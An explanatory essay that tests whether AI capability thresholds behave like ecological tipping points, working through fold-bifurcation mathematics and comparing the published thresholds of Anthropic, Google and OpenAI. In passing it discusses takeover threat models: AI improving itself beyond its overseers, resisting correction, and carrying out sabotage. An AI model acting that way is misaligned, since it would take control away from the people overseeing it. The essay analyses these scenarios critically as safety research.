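# Are AI capability thresholds tipping points? Early-warning theory and dangerous capability levels

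## What early-warning theory requires

Early-warning theory is a body of mathematics about systems that can shift abruptly from one stable condition to another. Ecologists and climate scientists have done much of the work on it, because lakes, fisheries and ocean currents sometimes change little for years under mounting pressure and then change a great deal at once. Its central result is that such a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as the shift approaches, and that this slowing shows up in ordinary measurements. People who build and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) also talk about early warnings, and they say that a model crosses a threshold when it becomes able to help someone make a weapon. They may not mean the same thing as an ecologist who says that a lake crosses a threshold when its water turns murky. If a dangerous level of ability is a tipping point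 in the ecologists' sense, their statistics might give warning of it. If it is a level that somebody has chosen on a rising curve, those statistics have nothing to detect, and a flat reading would give false reassurance.

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, an automatic process that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the program does well on its training data. Model scale is the size of a model and the amount of computation and data used to train it. A model generation is a developer's set of models of similar date and scale, later replaced by a newer and usually larger set. A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer or government judges that a model could contribute to severe harm and calls for stricter safeguards. Companies word these thresholds differently. Tests meant to show that a model is nearing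 a threshold are called early warning evaluations, but they are unrelated to the early-warning statistics described below.

### How a stable state disappears

A stable state is one to which a system returns after a small disturbance, and whatever pushes it back is the restoring force. In a clear, shallow lake, underwater plants provide much of this force. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how the plants take nutrients out of the water, shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae and hold the mud down. This keeps the water clear, which lets the plants grow. Phosphorus from sewage and farmland works against them by feeding the algae. The phosphorus level is a control parameter, the theory's term for a slowly changing outside condition that drives the system towards a tipping point.

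The simplest equation that behaves like this is

dx/dt = μ − x²

where x is the state of the system, dx/dt is the speed at which x changes, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is the control parameter. Large values of μ stand for safe conditions, and μ falls as conditions get worse. The equation leaves out nearly everything about lakes. Mathematicians take it seriously anyway, because a complicated system with many variables behaves like one of a handful of elementary equations once it is close enough to a tipping point, as Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*.

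The system is at rest when dx/dt is zero, which happens when x² = μ. For positive μ there are two such points, √μ and −√μ. Just above √μ, x² is larger than μ, so x falls; just below it, x² is smaller than μ, so x rises. This makes √μ a stable state. Around −√μ the signs are reversed, so any small push moves x further away, and the state is unstable. The system returns to √μ from any point above −√μ. Below −√μ, x keeps falling, and in a real system it stops only when it reaches another stable state.

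To find how fast the system recovers, write x = √μ + y, where y is a small disturbance. Putting this into the equation gives dy/dt = −2√μ·y − y². When y is small, y² is much smaller still and can go, which leaves dy/dt = −λy with

λ = 2√μ

The disturbance therefore dies away exponentially, and λ (lambda) is the recovery rate. At μ = 1 the recovery rate is 2, and a disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its size in half a unit of time. At μ = 0.01 the rate is 0.2, and this takes five units. At μ = 0 the rate is zero and the stable and unstable states have merged. For any lower μ there is no resting point, and x falls. This merger and disappearance of the two states is a fold bifurcation, and the decline of λ towards zero as the system approaches it is critical slowing down.

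The usual picture is a ball in a cup. As conditions worsen, the cup gets shallower, so the ball rolls back more slowly, and the rim on one side comes closer. In this equation the distance from the stable state to the rim is 2√μ, the same as the recovery rate, so the two shrink in proportion. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) note in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that the slowing occurs in any continuous model that approaches a fold, and that it typically starts far from the fold. Because of the square root, though, much of the slowing comes late. When μ has fallen from 1 to 0.25, the recovery rate has only halved.

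### What the noise gives away

The most direct test would be to disturb the system a little and time its return. Scheffer and colleagues point out that this carries little risk, since the disturbance can be very small, but that for most natural systems it is impractical. Nature supplies disturbances for free, however. Weather, births, deaths and any number of other influences keep knocking the state away from √μ, and the theory represents them as noise: a stream of small random kicks of strength σ (sigma), each independent of the last. A small deviation then follows

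dy/dt = −λy + σξ(t)

where ξ(t) is the random noise, with an average of zero. Two measurable quantities come out of this equation.

One is the variance, the average of y². Over a short time dt the restoring force shrinks y by a fraction λdt, and so shrinks y² by a fraction 2λdt. Over the same time the kicks add σ²dt to the average of y². The fluctuations settle at the size where loss and gain match, which is where 2λ times the variance equals σ², so that

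variance = σ²/(2λ)

The other is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each observation resembles the one before it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Suppose the deviation is y now and the next observation comes after a time Δt. The kicks in between are as likely to go up as down, so on average the deviation has shrunk to y·exp(−λΔt) by then, and

lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−λΔt)

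Le Penru and colleagues get the same results by solving the equation in full. Like Scheffer and colleagues, they treat λ as negative, so a minus sign appears in different places in different versions of the formulas.

With observations one unit of time apart, the numbers run as follows.

| μ | Recovery rate λ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 σ² |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.25 σ² |
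| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5 σ² |

The noise is equally strong in every row. The variance grows tenfold because each disturbance takes longer to fade and adds to what remains of earlier ones, which also makes successive observations more alike. These rises in variance and lag-1 autocorrelation are the main early-warning signals. The autocorrelation depends heavily on the time between observations. If they came ten units apart instead of one, it would be practically zero at μ = 1, about 0.02 at μ = 0.04 and only 0.14 at μ = 0.01, so an observer would see almost no rise until very late.

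More realistic equations show the same pattern. Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population in which growth levels off as numbers approach what the habitat can support, and the catch levels off once there are plenty of animals to take. They ran it with random disturbances, once far from the point of collapse and once close to it. Closer to collapse, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rose from 0.016 to 0.091, and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90. Both increases were predicted, but according to the formulas, that change in correlation should raise the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.6. It rose nearly sixfold, so slower recovery alone does not account for the increase. According to Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, variance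 in particular can change for other reasons, such as a change in the outside disturbances, so analysts tend to report it alongside autocorrelation.

### Why undoing the change does not undo the shift

The equation dx/dt = μ − x² covers only the neighbourhood of one fold and leaves open where the system goes afterwards. The harvesting model has the rest of the picture:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/K) − cx²/(x² + 1)

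Here x is the population, K is the number the habitat can support, and c is the maximum harvest rate, which is now the control parameter. Raising c lowers the population.

When K = 10 and c rises slowly, the population declines gradually to roughly 4.8 as c reaches about 2.60. There the stable state meets an unstable one and vanishes, and the population drops to a second stable state at about 0.4. If c then falls, the population stays low until c reaches about 1.79, where the low state vanishes too and the population climbs back to about 7.7. Plotting the resting population against c gives an S-shaped curve, with two stable states at each harvest rate between 1.79 and 2.60. Which one the population occupies depends on where it started. This is called hysteresis, and it means that returning c to its value just before the collapse does not restore the population.

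Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is a well-documented case. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, found that the lake lost its clear, plant-filled state in the late 1960s at phosphorus levels above 0.20 milligrams per litre and regained it only below 0.10. In 1979, managers cut the phosphorus inflow from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. The algae declined promptly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding fish, mainly bream, kept stirring up the sediment. Plants came back first in the shallowest parts, and for some years the lake had clear and murky water side by side. The whole lake cleared from 1996, after commercial fishing had removed much of the bream.

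Ibelings and colleagues note that field data alone cannot formally prove cause and effect. Experiments on whole lakes are better evidence. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues report that a strong but temporary removal of fish can make a murky lake permanently clear again, provided the nutrient level is not too high. Such a lake must have at least two stable states, because if it had only one, a temporary change would have only a temporary effect.

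Two stable states require a strong enough self-reinforcing process. In a minimal model from the same review, an unwanted property of the ecosystem, such as murkiness, decays at a constant rate and also promotes its own growth once it passes a certain level. Two stable states can exist only if this self-reinforcement, at its steepest, outpaces the decay. Murky water reinforces itself by shading out the plants that would have cleared it. Anyone who thinks another system has this kind of tipping point should therefore be able to name the equivalent process and give some reason to think it is strong enough.

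### Sudden changes of other kinds

Plenty of systems change sharply without passing a fold, and some of them show the signals anyway.

The most common is probably the steep but reversible response. Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, starts from an elastic band, which stretches when pulled and returns when released. Other systems react weakly over most of the range of conditions and very strongly around one value, yet still return along the same path when conditions do. The harvesting equation has a fold only when K is larger than the square root of 27, or about 5.2, and its response is reversible below that. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, used the same equation for plants under grazing and compared K = 10 (a fold), K = 5.2 (a steep but continuous decline) and K = 2 (a gradual decline). At each level of grazing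 they calculated variance and autocorrelation from 200 points of a simulated series, using the same sequence of noise every time.

Both signals rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gradual decline, where the recovery rate dips but never reaches zero. Kéfi and colleagues conclude that the signals cannot be used to identify what kind of change is coming, and that nothing yet available shows how close the system is to it. A rising variance is therefore poor evidence of a fold. The signals are more broadly useful as a sign that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, whatever change follows. They still require a stable level, because they measure how fast a system returns to it after a disturbance. The plants have such a level in all three cases, even the gradual decline.

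Noise can also carry a system over the rim while the stable state is still perfectly intact. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of the ocean current that carries heat northwards through the Atlantic, give the average wait for such a jump when the noise is weak. In the symbols used above it is

(π/√μ) · exp(8μ^(3/2)/(3σ²))

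With σ = 0.05, the wait at μ = 1 is more than 10^400 units of time, so in practice the jump never happens. The wait falls to about 80,000 units at μ = 0.04 and roughly 90 at μ = 0.01. The noise is the same in all three cases, and only the height of the rim changes. A system that drifts towards a fold will therefore often jump before it gets there, so the moment of the jump is hard to predict even when the trend is clear. A system that stays at a fixed μ until a rare large shock throws it out gives no warning, because its recovery rate never changes. Where noise is strong enough to throw the system back and forth between two states, Scheffer and colleagues count that flickering as a separate kind of warning, which does not depend on slowing down.

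A system can also tip because conditions change too fast. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) shows this with the fold equation. Suppose μ stays fixed, so that there is no fold to reach, while the stable state moves at a steady speed r, like a cup dragged across a table without changing shape. The system follows its stable state with a lag. Relative to the moving cup, the equation is dy/dt = μ − r − y², which is the old one with μ − r in place of μ. Once r exceeds μ, there is no resting point and the system falls behind for good. The recovery rate measured with conditions held still would be 2√μ throughout. If r gradually increases, the system does slow down relative to the moving cup, which may be why Dakos and colleagues allow that this type of tipping could show early warning. A single abrupt and lasting change in conditions gives no early warning.

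Slowing down can happen without a tipping point, and some tipping points happen without slowing down. Le Penru and colleagues therefore recommend establishing whether a system has alternative states to tip between before using statistical warning signals. They would look for evidence in theory, models, the feedbacks that hold the system in place and records of earlier shifts.

### Five conditions

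The remaining difficulty is having enough time to detect the warning. Variance and autocorrelation are properties of a system that has settled around its stable state, so the analyst needs a stretch of data long enough to estimate them but short enough that conditions barely change within it. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen examine a fold with settings fitted to sea temperatures, in which conditions take 110 years to reach the tipping point. With 50-year data windows, a rise in variance becomes statistically detectable only after the system has covered more than half of that journey. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at the same moment would take about 75 years of data. Near the end, the average wait for a jump caused by noise becomes shorter than the data window, and the warning is no longer useful. By their figures, the warning is usable for about 30 of the 110 years. Slowing down also makes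 estimation harder, because observations become more alike and each one adds less information.

The derivation above depends on five conditions, and a different step fails if any one of them is missing. The signals need these conditions to mean anything, which is a separate matter from how well they have worked on real lakes, climates and patients.

1. One state variable continues through time. The formulas describe a single quantity that wanders about its own stable state, and the autocorrelation compares that quantity with itself a moment earlier. What happened at the earlier moment has to carry over physically into the later one, as mud stirred up on Monday still clouds the water on Tuesday. In systems with many variables it must also be a variable in which the slowing shows up, and some do not show it.

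2. A restoring force acts on that variable. After a small disturbance something has to push the state back towards where it was. Without such a force there is no recovery rate, and so nothing that could fall to zero. A quantity that merely rises over time may pass any number of marks on the way up without meeting this condition.

3. A control parameter changes slowly compared with recovery. The system has to settle around its stable state faster than the stable state moves or weakens. *Tipping points in open systems* cites this as a requirement of the method and remarks that there is no general reason to expect it to hold. Slow is a matter of degree, and the margin shrinks near the fold. According to *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011), the usual formula for the variance near a fold holds until μ is of the order of its own rate of change to the power two thirds. If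 μ falls by 0.001 per unit of time, that means down to about 0.01. If it falls by 0.1 per unit of time, the formula already fails at about 0.2.

4. The noise is small and persistent. It has to be there all the time, because the fluctuations are the only thing the analyst can see. It has to be small, because the derivation threw away y² and because large kicks send the system over the rim early. Its strength should also stay about the same, since a change in the disturbances can raise or lower the variance with no change in stability.

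5. There are enough observations. They must come often enough to catch one disturbance before it has died away, and run for long enough to give a baseline from the time before the slowing began. The simulations of *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* used 200 points for each setting of the control parameter, with the setting held fixed while the points accumulated.

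## The view that a dangerous capability level is a tipping point

The idea that AI might reach a tipping point goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Politicians now use similar language. On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction (Self 2026, Politics.co.uk).

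People who share this fear usually expect AI progress to feed on itself, to speed up suddenly and to be impossible to undo. *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), a preprint that applies an equation from climate research to AI, identifies much the same features in Good's essay. A fold has all three, as the murky lakes in the previous section illustrate. People who worry that AI will improve itself, outrun its overseers and then resist correction are therefore worried about something much like a fold.

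A fold would also explain why smooth progress so far need not be reassuring. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI with nuclear fission. The number of new neutrons that each neutron produces rises smoothly as engineers add uranium, but the reaction dies out if that number is slightly below one and runs away if it is slightly above one. They also compare humans with chimpanzees, whose brains have the same main parts as ours but are a third to a quarter the size.

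The fission comparison is close to the theory, although it does not involve a fold. Below the threshold, a burst of neutrons dies away more slowly as the multiplication factor nears one. The burst halves in one generation at a factor of 0.5 and in about 69 generations at 0.99. The chimpanzee comparison is weaker evidence. It suggests that a modest difference in brain size can go with an enormous difference in results, but it does not identify any state that our ancestors' brains kept returning to and then lost.

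### Misalignment as the thing that tips

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, expresses the view mathematically. The state x is some measurable attribute of an AI system, such as its misalignment, meaning how far its aims depart from those its developers intended. Perrier does not specify the control parameter α, which might be the computation or data used in training, a measure of the system's power or autonomy, or the strength of attacks on its safeguards.

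Perrier assumes that when α is below a critical value α_c, the system has a safe, stable state with x near zero. Above α_c that state disappears and the system jumps to a new one, x̃, far from zero. The loss Y is zero below α_c and increases with the size of x̃ above it. Because α fluctuates at random, there is always some chance that it crosses α_c.

The central theorem says that, for large y,

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

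where Pr means probability and the offset η(y) (eta) shrinks to zero as y grows. In words, the chance of an enormous loss is practically the chance of crossing the threshold. Perrier adds that the losses are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme losses are rare but common enough to dominate the total. The result would be very useful if it held. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, but people can measure computation or autonomy.

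The mathematics does not hold together as it stands. Perrier's working example is the potential V = x³ − αx. A potential is a landscape whose slope drives the system, so that dx/dt = −dV/dx, which here gives

dx/dt = α − 3x²

Apart from the factor of 3, this is the fold equation from the previous section with α in place of μ. It has a stable state at √(α/3) when α is above zero and none when α is below zero. The safe state exists above the threshold and vanishes as α falls, which is the reverse of what Perrier describes. Using V = x³ + αx fixes this, because the stable state is then at √(−α/3) for negative α and vanishes as α rises through zero. The recovery rate becomes 2√(−3α), so the corrected model predicts critical slowing down, which Perrier does not mention. The theorem does not involve time, and the paper leaves random dynamics to future work.

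A more serious problem is the size of the jump. Near a fold, a square-root law describes where the system rests before it tips. Perrier applies this law to x̃, the state after the jump, and makes x̃ proportional to (α − α_c)^½. A system that had only just crossed the threshold would then hardly move, since an excess of 0.0001 would shift it by about 0.01. At a real fold, the size of the drop depends on where the next stable state is, so in the harvesting model the population collapses however slightly the harvest exceeds its critical rate. An equation for the neighbourhood of a single fold contains no next state. Adding one, with a higher power of x in the potential, repairs the model but makes the jump a fixed, finite size.

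The offset η(y) has a related problem. The theorem requires it to shrink as the loss y grows, which happens only if the jump becomes infinitely large as α falls to α_c. Perrier assumes that it does, but the proof ends with an offset that grows with y. If the loss is proportional to the size of the jump, the square-root law makes η(y) proportional to y², so it is a hundred times larger for a loss of 10 than for a loss of 1. This contradiction can be resolved in two ways.

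One option is to use a negative power, which the paper lists as an alternative, so that x̃ is proportional to (α − α_c)^(−½). The offset then shrinks as 1/y². The inequality in the theorem must be reversed, because losses above y now come from values of α between α_c and α_c + η(y), and the probability of such a loss also falls as 1/y². This is a real heavy tail, and it requires only that α has some ordinary chance of landing near the threshold. However, crossings that barely pass the threshold now cause the worst losses, which doesn't happen at a fold.

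The alternative is to keep the growing offset and give up the claim that it shrinks. A loss above y then requires α to exceed the threshold by an amount proportional to y². Losses are heavy-tailed only if α is, and if α follows a bell curve, very large losses are extraordinarily unlikely. Perrier partly concedes this by requiring "a suitable tail" in the distribution of α in the last step of the proof. On this reading, the theorem assumes the heavy tail it was meant to explain.

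Loss is defined as zero below the threshold α_c, so the probability of any loss is still no greater than the probability of crossing it. If a developer can keep the chance of crossing below one in a thousand, the chance of catastrophe is also below one in a thousand. But this bound depends only on the assumption that nothing bad happens below α_c, so it would hold equally if a committee had chosen α_c and the system had no fold.

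### Capability as the thing that tips

In Perrier's model, capability, if it appears at all, is one of the pressures on the system. *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* makes it the state. Capability X follows

dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX)

where a, p and q are constants, with p larger than q. F is an outside forcing that rises steadily with time and stands for growing computation, data, deployment and investment. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. F pushes capability up, and −aX represents the difficulties that hold it back. The term a(p + q)X² is a feedback through which capability speeds its own growth, and −apqX³ is a limit that matters only when X is large.

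The simplest case has a = p = 1 and q = 0, which removes the limit:

dX/dt = F − X + X²

For F below 0.25 there are two resting points, and the lower one, (1 − √(1 − 4F))/2, is stable. Small disturbances around it decay at the rate √(1 − 4F). The two points merge at F = 0.25, so this is a fold. The preprint's equation has no noise, but adding the random kicks from the previous section, with observations one unit of time apart, gives the following.

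| Forcing F | Resting capability X | Recovery rate λ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 σ² |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 1.1 σ² |
| 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 2.5 σ² |

So this model predicts early-warning signals. If AI capability obeyed it, and F rose slowly enough, an analyst with a long series of measurements could in principle detect that the threshold was approaching. Even without noise, the model predicts that returns to investment grow as the threshold gets nearer. The resting capability responds to a small increase in F by an amount proportional to 1/λ, so the same small increase adds five times as much capability at F = 0.24 as at F = 0. The preprint mentions that real scaling may bring diminishing returns, and treats them as a possible source of the limiting term.

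Past the fold, capability in the quadratic version goes to infinity in a finite time, though not immediately. In one of the preprint's examples, the fold comes about 270 units of time after the start, and capability keeps rising gently for a while afterwards. By the preprint's formula, it becomes infinite roughly 44 units after the fold. Such a system could be past the point of no return while its growth still looked ordinary.

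With the limit restored and a = 1, p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, the fold comes at F ≈ 0.29, where X jumps from about 0.63 to about 3.2 and stops. Hysteresis is now extreme. If F drops back to zero, X settles at 3, and returning to the low state would take a forcing of about −0.29. Computation and investment cannot be negative, so withdrawing them could not reverse the jump in this model. This is the strongest version of the irreversibility that people fear, and it follows from the equation without further assumptions.

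In the preprint's model, X originally stood for a change in temperature. It is now an "idealized AI capability or performance variable" that is not calibrated on data, and the model is not derived from how engineers build AI. A table matches the stable state with constrained technological growth, the fold with the threshold for self-improvement, and the blow-up with an idealised "singularity". The author calls all of this an analogy and a template, and does not predict infinite growth.

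The argument depends heavily on the restoring force, −aX, which would make capability fall back towards zero if the forcing stopped. A trained model does not lose its abilities when its developer stops spending, so X can hardly be the ability of a single model. It might be a property of a whole line of models or of the field, but then someone has to show that this property returns towards equilibrium after a disturbance.

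### A critical point in the rules of a simulation

In an earlier paper, *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of a critical point to a different worry, that AI systems might become unstable as they grew more complex. They simulated hypothetical AI systems, each with between 2 and 20 scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and used the average score to represent a system's complexity. Scores rose by random steps until the average passed 0.8, then stopped rising steadily and fluctuated at random with much larger steps.

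They chose 0.8 as "an arbitrary marker" and programmed the extra volatility to begin above it, so the simulation could only produce instability that they had put in. Their detector looked for a sudden increase in the spread of the scores, and they counted a detection as correct if it came within ten steps after the threshold was crossed. On new simulations, it succeeded 63% of the time with 2 benchmarks and 96% with 20. In a later journal version, Susnjak and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with two established statistical methods.

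These results show that many benchmarks are better than few for noticing that volatility has already begun, but they have no bearing on advance warning. Below 0.8, the rules don't depend on the threshold and nothing pulls the scores back to a resting level, so there is no recovery rate that could fall before the threshold.

### What drives and what tips

The proposals disagree about what to treat as the slowly changing pressure and what to treat as the state that tips, which is the most basic choice in any model of tipping. Other work adds more candidates. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) uses the number of a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and puts the critical size at about 7 billion. Developers passed that size years ago, between OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Whether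 abilities jump at particular sizes is disputed. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a ratio: how strongly better AI speeds up AI research, divided by how fast further progress gets harder. Above one, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Burtsev stresses that the ratio can pass one at any level of capability, which would make a fixed capability threshold the wrong place to look for a tipping point.

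In two models of society, AI is the source of pressure, and any tipping happens in something other than AI. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), rising AI capability drives human skill down. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the control parameter is the machine's capacity, and a stable state disappears in a fold bifurcation when that capacity reaches 11.98.

| Source | What changes slowly | What is supposed to tip |
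|---|---|---|
| Perrier | Computation, data, power, autonomy or attacks | An attribute such as misalignment |
| *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* | Forcing from computation, data, deployment and investment | AI capability |
| Susnjak and colleagues | Average benchmark score | The same scores |
| *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* | Number of parameters | What the model can do |
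| Burtsev | Strength of feedback relative to rising difficulty | Whether small improvements compound |
| *The enrichment paradox* | AI capability | Human skill |
| *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* | Machine capacity | The joint state of people and machines |

Whether capability is the state or the control parameter matters in practice, because critical slowing down appears in the state and not in the control parameter. If capability is the state, a developer who tests successive models is at least measuring the right variable. If capability is the control parameter, those tests measure how close it has come to some value. Any early-warning signal would then be in misalignment or human skill, which the tests may not record, so a flat variance in test scores would not be evidence for or against an approaching tipping point.

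### What is missing from the evidence

To apply the models of Perrier, the preprint, and Susnjak and colleagues to real AI, researchers would first have to define the state and measure it. Misalignment has no agreed scale, the preprint's X is deliberately idealised, and an average of benchmark scores depends on which benchmarks are included. Researchers would then have to disturb the state slightly and check whether it recovers. In Perrier's model, this might mean nudging an AI model towards misaligned behaviour and checking whether ordinary training corrects it, and whether the correction takes longer as computation or autonomy increases. If the deviation persists, there is no safe state to lose, and the potential V does not describe the system.

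They would also have to show that the feedback is strong enough. A self-reinforcing process does not by itself produce a fold, as the gradual and reversible versions of the harvesting model show, and in the June 2026 preprint the author chooses the strength of the feedback. Finally, they would need evidence of a second state, or of runaway growth, beyond the threshold. Perrier explicitly makes the recommendation to monitor α conditional on someone finding these relationships in actual systems, and none of the three works reports finding them.

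A person can think AI is extremely dangerous without accepting this view. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" to the question of whether AI will cross critical thresholds, and they think it fairly likely that AI will come to improve itself very fast. But they say their argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone does not depend on this. It requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter to them because, they say, nobody knows how far today's systems are from one, so waiting until the danger is obvious might leave too little time to act.

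## The view that thresholds are lines people draw

Companies set capability thresholds by starting from a harm, working out what someone would need in order to cause it, and asking whether a model could supply the missing part. They do not start from an equation with a stable state. If that is all a threshold is, a model that crosses one has passed a test but has not become less stable, and a model just below the threshold may be almost identical to one just above it.

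Anthropic published the first document of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The best evidence for this view is how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI word and use their own thresholds.

### From a path to harm to a threshold

The first threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, concerns known types of chemical and biological weapon. A model reaches it if it has "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. The danger is that the model could replace the skill that a person who wants to do this lacks. Anthropic's safeguards address this danger with programs that screen out dangerous requests and answers,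 controls on who gets wider access, and security against theft of the model.

Anthropic's second threshold concerns a well-funded team wanting to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. The team has trained scientists but lacks one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for that specialist.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, derives "critical capability levels" from the main foreseeable ways in which a model could lead to severe harm. Each level is the smallest set of abilities that a model would need for that. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the first such level if it gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".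 Uplift means how much more someone can do with the model than without it. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked capability level" for the same weapons by changing the harm from severe to significant and keeping the rest of the wording much the same.

OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is a plausible causal path to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI then sets two levels. A model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known threats, which means help they could not have got otherwise. "Critical" is for abilities that open up a new kind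 of threat.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | No baseline given |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team | Develop and use a new weapon without a leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, first critical level | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
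| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |

None of these columns contains a condition that a model returns to after a disturbance. Changing any of them moves the threshold without changing any model. For example, if OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2026 instead of 2021, the same model would provide less extra help and might drop below High.

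Some thresholds depend on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. A company could move a model past that threshold by giving it more access, and reverse the change by removing that access.

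OpenAI's criteria include a condition that resembles hysteresis, because the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. But this condition is about harm to the victims of an attack. A developer who discovers that a model has crossed a threshold can usually withdraw it and go back to the previous one. The exception is a model whose weights someone has stolen or published, since nobody can recall the copies. That is a point of no return, but it depends on who has the weights and applies equally to models below the threshold.

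### Same model, different verdict

People chose every part of these definitions and can change them, as Anthropic often has. In October 2024 it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. Reaching that threshold now led to more testing instead of stricter safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the ability did not require them at the level it first considered. In March 2025 it divided its thresholds for automated AI research into two levels. Explaining that month's changes, it wrote that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". According to Williams and Freund, the February 2026 rewrite replaced the two AI research levels with one and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic revised the AI research threshold again in April and July 2026, and the threshold for new weapons in May.

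A company may revise a threshold because it can better measure something real, just as surveyors redraw coastlines when their measurements improve. Revision alone therefore doesn't prove that a threshold marks nothing real. Stronger evidence that people draw these lines is that a company's verdict on a model can change even when the model and the threshold stay the same.

Under Google's framework, a model that has reached a critical level may still be acceptable to release, depending on how much risk Google judges to remain once its safeguards are in place. For misuse risks, Google may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well protected they are. It reasons that releasing another model probably adds little risk if equally capable ones are already available with few safeguards.

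Suppose Google holds back a model in March because its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks are too weak. In April a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and Google could then decide that its own model is acceptable. The model has not changed, and it is still at the critical level, because Google defines that level by comparison with a world without generative AI. Google's decision can therefore depend on what a competitor does, whereas a lake's critical phosphorus level does not depend on the state of a neighboring lake.

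OpenAI has a similar rule. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it announces the change publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic requires its board and an independent trust to approve a risk report that relies heavily on this kind of comparison. Google, by contrast, does not list other companies' models among the factors for releasing a model that has reached its critical levels for AI research, but it may consider those companies' security when deciding how well to protect its own models.

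Someone who believes in tipping points can reply that release decisions are policy, and that the world the policy deals with could still contain a fold. The documents cannot rule this out. A chosen line may lie close to a real tipping point or nowhere near one, as with planetary boundaries, the limits that Earth scientists propose for human pressure on the planet.

Anthropic does intend one of its thresholds to lie close to a tipping point. In July 2026 it wrote that its threshold for automated AI research should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that speeds up its own development. It also admitted that this had been difficult to turn into something measurable. The threshold is still a round number, a doubling of the rate of progress. But the argument that thresholds are only lines people draw is much stronger for weapons and cyberattacks than for AI research.

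### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite of its policy in February, it reported that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. If a threshold were simply a pass mark, that should have been easy to tell.

Anthropic's main example is biology. Its models pass most of the quick, easy tests, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies finish. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

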